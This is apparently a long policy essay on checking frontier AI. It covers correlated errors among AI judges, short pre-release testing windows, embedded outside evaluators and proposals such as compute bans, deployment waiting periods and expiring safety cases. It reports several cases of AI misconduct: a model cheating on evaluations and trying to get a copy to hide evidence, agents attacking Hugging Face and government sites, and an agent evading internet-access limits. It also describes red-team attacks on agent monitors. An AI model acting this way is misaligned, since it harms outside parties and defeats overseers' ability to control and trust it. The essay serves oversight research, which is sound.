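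### Why many AI reviewers may amount to few

A regulator might try to compensate for unreliable reviewers by using more of them. Suppose five reviewers each miss a flaw 30% of the time. If they miss it independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each reviewer's misses come from a cause that affects everyone, such as an error in the textbooks they all learned from. That cause alone makes all five miss 3% of flaws, because a tenth of 30% is 3%. More generally, if each reviewer misses a share m of flaws and a share c of those misses has a common cause, the chance that all n reviewers miss a flaw is

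cm + (1 − cm)qⁿ, where q = m(1 − c)/(1 − cm)

Here q is the chance that a reviewer misses a flaw that the common cause does not hide.

| Reviewers | All misses independent | A tenth of misses have a common cause | Half of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 15% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 3% | 15% |

Going from five reviewers to twenty hardly helps when their errors have a common cause. A regulator would do better to find one reviewer who isn't subject to that cause.

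Experiments suggest that AI models share more than a tenth of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

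This matters when one AI model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Newer studies estimate how many independent reviewers a panel is worth. If ρ is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together, then n reviewers provide about as much independent information as

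n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to models that chose the better of two answers.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
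| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two sets of instructions | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

At a correlation of 0.56, even a million judges would provide less information than two independent ones. The three frontier models in that row made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues also found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, so using reviewers from several companies may add little independence.

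The panels' agreement was also misleading. In Kohli's main test, each model was wrong about a third of the time, much like the reviewers in the example above. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. In up to 28% of the samples that Hossain and colleagues drew to compare AI systems, one system looked significantly better than another when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but the difference was not significant when they counted each test question only once.

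The equivalent number of judges describes how much information an average of the judges' errors contains, but it does not predict how often a majority will be right. Some of the "errors" in Kohli's test may be reasonable answers, because people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. Neither study involved a long technical document, so the correlation between AI systems reviewing a world model could be higher or lower.

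Mixing strong and weak models made panels more independent, because weaker models make different mistakes, but they also make more of them. In the main comparison by Hossain and colleagues, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second set of questions, about the safety of AI answers, the mixed panel did better.

Majority voting may be the wrong way to use a panel of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but often a model had the right answer and the others outvoted it.

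A safety regulator does not need most reviewers to agree that a flaw exists if someone can check for it. The regulator could collect every objection, have a validator remove the weak ones, as in one-sided verification, and send the rest to engineers who can inspect the equipment. This would help with errors that at least one reviewer notices. For errors that every model shares, the regulator needs other evidence, such as a measurement from the grid or an account from an engineer who has repaired the inverters.

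### Whether AI will ease or worsen the shortage of checking

AI can also increase the amount of work that needs checking. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research tools, describes one system that writes a complete paper for about $15 and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. It concludes that AI systems still produce research-like work faster than anyone can verify it, and that automated reviews can be too lenient or open to manipulation.

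*Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay for policymakers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science. Its main example is Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Within two days it gave five hypotheses and ranked first the explanation his team had spent most of a decade working out. Penadés could recognise the right answer because of his team's unpublished experiments. Another laboratory with the same list would still have had to test the hypotheses.

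The essay recommends more money for laboratories, including automated ones, and AI tools for peer reviewers, but concedes that automation cannot make cells grow faster. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in more detail in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They expect fields where computers can check the results to advance sooner than fields that need physical tests. Old data can't entirely replace those tests because it mostly shows what happened under past conditions, and simulations may differ from reality in ways that an AI agent learns to exploit. More precise medicine might slow some trials by dividing patients into smaller groups.

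Others doubt that increasing output helps at all. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that progress has been constant or slowing. Scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number grows, attention tends to go to those that are already famous. AI could make this worse by producing still more papers, and errors that take years to find. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, misuse of machine learning had already caused errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI became common.

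They acknowledge that their evidence for a slowdown in science rests on indirect measures, such as citation patterns and surveys about Nobel prizes. They also think AI could help find errors if journals and funders rewarded that work as well as publication.

The more optimistic view is that automated checking can replace much of human review. Thang Luong, who led work on one of Google DeepMind's mathematical systems, expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can review them, so he says automated verification must become standard. He wants it to combine formal proof with checks of ordinary mathematical writing, and thinks the same techniques might later help other fields. The results for OSVerify give the optimistic view some support, at least in mathematics.

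Ma (2026) doubts in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that better AI will be enough. One person with a better generator can produce thousands of plausible papers, but someone has to run a better checker on each one. People who want to flood journals can also keep using cheap, unreliable models. Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, likewise expects the ability to test claims to become scarcer than the ability to propose them.

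These views conflict less once review by reading is distinguished from laboratory testing. Suppose AI increases the number of candidate drugs from 200 a year to 2,000, while a laboratory can test only 100 a year. The share it tests falls from half to a twentieth. The laboratory may still find more useful drugs than before if AI is good at choosing the best 100, but if AI ranks the candidates poorly, the laboratory gains little and many good ones wait to be tested. Faster review shortens the time spent reading, but the laboratory can still test only 100 drugs a year.

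A safety regulator is in a better position than a journal to check submissions. Few companies apply to run a regional power grid, and the regulator can charge them for the checks and tell them how to present their evidence. Ma proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a map of the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. A regulator could require a blueprint for each safety case, so that reviewers don't have to reconstruct the argument from prose. This would matter more as AI makes it easy for developers to submit thousands of pages.

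### Verified findings and understood ones

Even reliable AI checking could leave people with results that nobody can explain. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding has passed checks that scientists accept, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding has also passed those checks, but people can explain, defend and challenge it without relying entirely on the AI system that produced it.

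Hardwig's argument about trusting experts left open whether a machine could take the expert's place. Heidari and Mohseni argue that trusting a human expert keeps the understanding within the community, where others can question the expert and hold them to account. If only an AI system can follow the reasoning, nobody can do this. They accept that a reliable AI system might still give people knowledge, much as a truthful witness does.

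Heidari and Mohseni would allow the use of verified findings that no one can explain, on four conditions. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked. Papers should state whether any person can explain the result. Later work that relies on an unexplained result should acknowledge this. Funders should pay researchers to understand such results. Those researchers should begin with findings that many others depend on, or whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse.

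One objection is that safety requires only reliability, which is reasonable when people can measure reliability directly. Anaesthetists, for example, had a long record of operations, watched each patient and could usually respond if something went wrong. The same reasoning could support relying on an AI agent that has completed millions of representative tasks, if its failures are immediately visible and easy to undo.

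When testing cannot cover the failures that matter, safety requires understanding. The grid operator cannot observe enough large disturbances to measure how often the controller fails during them, so the safety case must rely on reasons to believe the world model. Someone must be able to state those reasons and recognise when they no longer apply. If a new kind of inverter becomes popular, an engineer who understands why the controller depends on inverter behaviour will know that the old certificate needs to be reviewed, but one who knows only that the proof was valid may not.

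People also need to understand a system when they have to act during a failure. The crews of the 737 MAX had to work out what was wrong while several alerts sounded at once. Grid operators who take over from an AI controller during a blackout would need to know enough about what it had been doing to avoid making things worse.

For the grid, engineers would need to understand the assumptions behind the proof, when those assumptions might fail, and the backup controller, but not every line of the proof. Similarly, when two mathematicians used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, the computer checked more cases than a person could, but people had designed the strategy and could examine the program.

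AI systems could help by explaining the model, but a fluent explanation may persuade people even if it is wrong. Heidari and Mohseni suggest testing whether researchers can answer for their work without AI. A regulator could similarly test the grid's engineers by describing a disturbance they have not seen and asking them to predict, without AI, which assumptions it would strain and what the controller would do. The regulator could then compare their predictions with a simulation or, where safe, a staged test. If the engineers cannot make useful predictions, the regulator could limit the controller to a part of the grid where operators can quickly restore the old system.

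## How long frontier AI models are checked before release, and what is found later

Outside reviewers need time to understand a frontier model, and its developer decides how much they get. According to NPR's September 2026 article *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law requires developers to have outsiders test their models. The European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers do so.

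### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and that the lead has changed 17 times since then. In data that run to June 2026, the median model led for about seven weeks. If a six-month test had started on the day a typical model took the lead, three more models would have led before the test ended.

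The seven-week figure measures competition between developers, and some leads were tiny. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, each with an uncertainty range more than 11 points wide. And a hospital or grid operator may keep using a model long after a rival has passed it.

How often a developer replaces its own model matters more to a regulator. According to the release dates in Epoch's table, OpenAI released five new versions after GPT-5 in August 2025, ending with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, an average of one every 52 days. Two of them each came only 28 days after the previous version. Anthropic averaged 74 days between versions of Claude Opus in the year to May 2026, then released Fable 5 twelve days after the last of them.

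These gaps limit how long a test's results describe the newest version, but the test itself can last longer than a gap because developers can test one model while they train the next.

### From six months to a few days

GPT-4 went through six months of testing before its release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*; Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). People involved in the testing complained that it was less thorough and had too few resources.

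OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation helps testers ask a model thousands of questions and grade the answers, but it helps less with tests that need specially collected data, extra training of the model and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run such tests for biological weapons only on older, less capable models.

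The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 is rough, because the two periods may not cover the same work. But OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it, so it could probably have given testers an early version for longer. After testing an early version, though, the developer may change the model. A former OpenAI employee called this bad practice, while the company said the versions it tested were nearly identical to the final ones.

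### Testing periods in 2026

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit but then got four days, NPR reports. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, evaluators often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

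METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the companies that build them, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). METR also lists two exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that agents inside four companies might start operating outside the companies' control.

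| Reviewer | What it examined | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Astra's abilities in biology | 4 business days | Less time than agreed, for a narrower assessment |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Not stated | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning |
| METR | Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, published in March | 3 weeks, one person | Some of the monitoring and security systems |
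| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, published in October | 3 weeks, two people | The internal monitoring system |
| METR | Agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | Non-public information from all four companies |

AEF-1 recommends twenty business days, or four weeks, which is well within the seven weeks that a typical model stays in the lead. OpenAI could have allowed that much time by delaying Astra about three weeks or by letting SecureBio start three weeks earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". Faster AI reviewers would get more done in the four days, but the companies would still set the deadline.

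More time would not have solved METR's main difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol either. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates reliable. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress.

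METR found the cheating partly reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had noticed similar incidents and reported them to METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. This suggested that OpenAI's staff would also notice something worse. But METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

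A clean result from the next model would therefore be hard to interpret. METR thinks tests before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Attacking the monitors is one way to make progress, because it shows what kinds of misbehaviour they would miss. One METR employee found several new weaknesses in three weeks at Anthropic.

### What evaluators expect tests to predict

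Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a system built around it and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

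Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models have become so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to evaluate how the models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

These evaluators still think their work is useful. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, said evaluations are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen said there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not cheat to pursue any long-term goal beyond the task. Neither claim gives a failure rate for ordinary use.

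### How long incidents took to come out

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI systems had acted against outsiders without permission. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported two further cases at OpenAI in September.

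| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September |
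| An OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. The delay was therefore mostly labour-limited, and better monitoring, possibly by AI, might have caught the agents during the attack.

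At least three months passed before Anthropic's earliest incident became public, which is longer than a typical model stays in the lead. During that time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A regulator relying on public information would have had to judge both releases without knowing about the breaches.

At least three of the four incidents happened during testing or training, so a certificate that a regulator issues at release would have come too late to prevent them. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing just before release is therefore inadequate for managing the risk. The grid controller can also be dangerous before release if its developer tests it on a computer connected to the real grid.

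### When tests and incidents stopped a developer

Tests before release have also worked. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so this is good evidence that test results can affect the company's decisions. It is weaker evidence that tests catch rare faults, because a model that does not reliably stay within its scope presumably strays often enough for a short test to detect it.

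Tests can also reveal dangerous abilities quickly. OpenAI suspected that Astra had done well on one hacking test because its training data included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. During that test, Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. OpenAI classed Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" and strengthened its protections. It also introduced an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block the model before OpenAI's own staff use it.

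Developers stopped some work after incidents as well:

- On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic stopped its outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).
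- After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

Pausing training is easier than grounding an airline's fleet because it doesn't affect existing customers. But these pauses came after agents had already reached other people's systems. They show that developers can react within days or weeks of learning about a problem, and give little indication of how soon developers would discover the next one.

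### What the incidents cannot show

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to NPR, the state alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified.

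Even if the figure is right, calculating a failure rate also requires the number of test runs. Eighty incidents would be a rate of one in a thousand over 80,000 runs, but one in a million over 80 million. The state and the company may also disagree about what counts as losing control. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless one with the same agents, so comparing companies by their disclosures could favor the careless one.

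Comparisons over time have the same weakness. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attack on Hugging Face prompted many admissions from developers, including one about an Australian government website. Some of the increase in admissions probably came from companies looking harder for problems.

Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many incidents everyone has missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. If the first search finds a incidents, the second finds b, and c of them appear in both, the estimated total is

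ab / c

Suppose a company finds 20 incidents, outside researchers find 10, and 5 are on both lists. The company found half of the incidents that the outsiders found, so it probably finds about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 40. The two lists together contain 25, so about 15 remain unfound. But if both groups overlook the same kinds of incident, the real total is higher. The method also requires the company's full list.

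The record also excludes faults that take a year or more to appear, because none of the 2026 models has been in use that long. This limits the comparison between three months and the 4.2 years that a typical safety problem with a new drug took to emerge.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can start months before a release and see incidents that the company has not published. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised a programme for such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company too.

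On 15 October, Anthropic said that six employees of the outside evaluator METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to those publicly without revealing what they hide. Other evaluators at Anthropic have much less freedom, and SecureBio, for example, needs approval to publish.

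OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms announced by OpenAI and Apollo Research, one of the four.

| Organisation | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
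| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment is under discussion |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

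Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't already approved. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon.

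OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Even so, thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Yet OpenAI had asked for something similar in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to examine whether its teams had kept to the conditions of a safety case.

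OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Under these rules, an evaluator at Boeing who had heard about the ten-second simulator test in conversation, but had none of the internal documents that recorded the result, could have told the public only that Boeing had declined to confirm something.

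Evaluators may also not be independent, because the companies choose them. NPR reports that Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models for free and shares a building with some of their staff. Evaluators with no such ties are hard to find, since most people who know enough about frontier models have worked with someone at the companies that build them.

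Embedded evaluators have more time, but their reports may still come out after the next model is released. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If Apollo started work in mid-November, it would finish in mid-March 2027. At the pace of early 2026, OpenAI would have released two new versions by then. Apollo's findings about a particular model would be out of date, but its findings about how OpenAI trains and monitors its models would remain useful as long as the company kept the same methods.

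## Proposals for deciding without a settled consensus

People who accept that scientific agreement will come too late to inform a launch decision disagree about what to do instead. Some would ban the most dangerous systems until scientists agree. Others would impose a fixed waiting period on developers, approve a narrow use for a limited time, or strengthen society's defences so that a bad decision does less harm.

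### A ban until scientists agree

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would end only once a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a treaty that would put such a ban into practice, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit.

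Scher and colleagues argue that nobody could correct a mistake, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might take control and kill everyone before any regulator could withdraw it. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues point out that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover new training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which cut the computing needed for a given ability to about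 a third each year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate for ten years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes about 6 × 10²⁸ today.

The statement does not name anyone to declare the consensus. The treaty's Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China, would presumably decide. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several possible conditions for lifting the ban, including a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence.

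The council could use a survey to decide when to lift the ban. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The council might agree in advance to keep the ban until fewer than 5% of respondents give such an answer. But the result would depend on whom the council surveyed, and a government that wanted to lift the ban could argue for including people less worried about the risk. Citation networks would be a worse test, because they cannot show what a field agrees on.

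A more serious objection is that the ban might prevent scientists from collecting the evidence they need to agree. They could test alignment methods only on the weaker systems the treaty allows, and might reasonably doubt that the results apply to a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project as another condition for lifting the ban. Such a project could build stronger systems in small steps and test each one, but governments would have to approve the first steps before any consensus existed.

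AI might shorten the wait by doing the alignment research. Scher and colleagues wouldn't rely on this approach, though they think it could work if companies were much more cautious than they are now. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy, yet scientists would be relying on AI to assess whether AI systems are reliable.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, could help authoritarian governments and would end America's lead. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also concede that governments are not yet willing to sign, and they propose starting with transparency measures.

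### Fixed waiting periods

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before a company's own staff start using a new model. This would not require anyone to judge whether scientists agree. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that identifies the exact version without revealing the weights. For a set number of days after that, the company may use that version only for safety testing.

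The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents. OpenAI describes a long-running model that took an hour to find a way around the limits on its outside access, where earlier models had stopped. The auditor could release one version early in an emergency, such as the need to counter a harmful model. Training could continue during the wait, because annawang worries that stopping it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

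A legal minimum would stop developers from cutting testers' time, as OpenAI did when SecureBio had four days to assess Astra. But ten calendar days include at most eight working days, and the European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 appropriate for most evaluations, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Even the 90-day limit would miss a failure that takes four months to appear, such as the maintenance agent erasing its only good backup.

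On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay had helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues. Most of that benefit probably came from the extra staff, so a company that only waited would probably gain less.

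Amodei mainly wants to slow the cycle in which AI systems help build their successors, but the waiting periods may not slow it much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested two waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. These figures come from a single forecasting model. They also measure only delay, and a wait that hardly slows AI progress could still give testers time to find a fault.

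A voluntary wait is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original training schedule, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic mentioned one in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Filing a hash would show when the wait began, but an auditor would still need access to the company's systems to know whether anyone had used the model early.

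The public might also be better placed than the company's testers to find some faults. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that the clock should start only when the public can use the model. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust a model enough to release it, it should not trust the model to build its successor. This is persuasive for models that might act against their developers, but less so for models that are dangerous mainly because strangers would use them for hacking. *Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes) warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and its own use of the model.

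A stricter version would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. At OpenAI's recent pace of one version every 52 days, its researchers would be working with a model about five versions old. That would leave time to discover many slow failures, provided people were using the model for other work in the meantime. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider this rule about as good as, or slightly worse than, a cap on the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. They expect the cap to slow progress sooner and the rule to have better long-term effects, and would ideally combine the two.

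### Safety cases and certificates that expire

A regulator that imposes a ban or waits must still decide what to do when the ban or wait ends. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a particular context. That context can be as narrow as the evidence requires, so a regulator can approve a limited use of a system without deciding whether the system is safe everywhere.

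OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This partly answers the objection to late testing that METR raised in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

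Seven weeks later, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model during training, and more on the model's own good behaviour once people are using it.

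Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI shows how such an argument fits together. According to thezvi, Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because a record that shows no attempts is much weaker evidence of safety if the model can hide its reasoning.

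Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades. He suggested that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, much as they develop their products. Critics could then check how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves its open questions. Putting an expiry date on permission would enforce revision, because the permission would end unless the developer produced better evidence. A provisionally approved drug, by contrast, stays on sale if the regulator does nothing.

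The methods may be too immature for even a limited certificate to mean much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a regulatory plan from OpenAI and finds that the plan gives far more detail on overriding other laws than on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who should assess models. Without those details, two regulators could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed requiring each large developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company, and setting up a system of ratings and assignments so that companies can't choose the most lenient evaluator. Under the proposal, a government agency could block risky models.

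An expiry date is also hard to enforce if the operator has already dismantled its old system, so a temporary certificate has to require the operator to keep that system ready for use.

### Defences that need no agreement

In its first plan for Safeguarded AI, from early 2024, the British funding agency ARIA wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", verified systems that prevent unsafe actions from taking effect.

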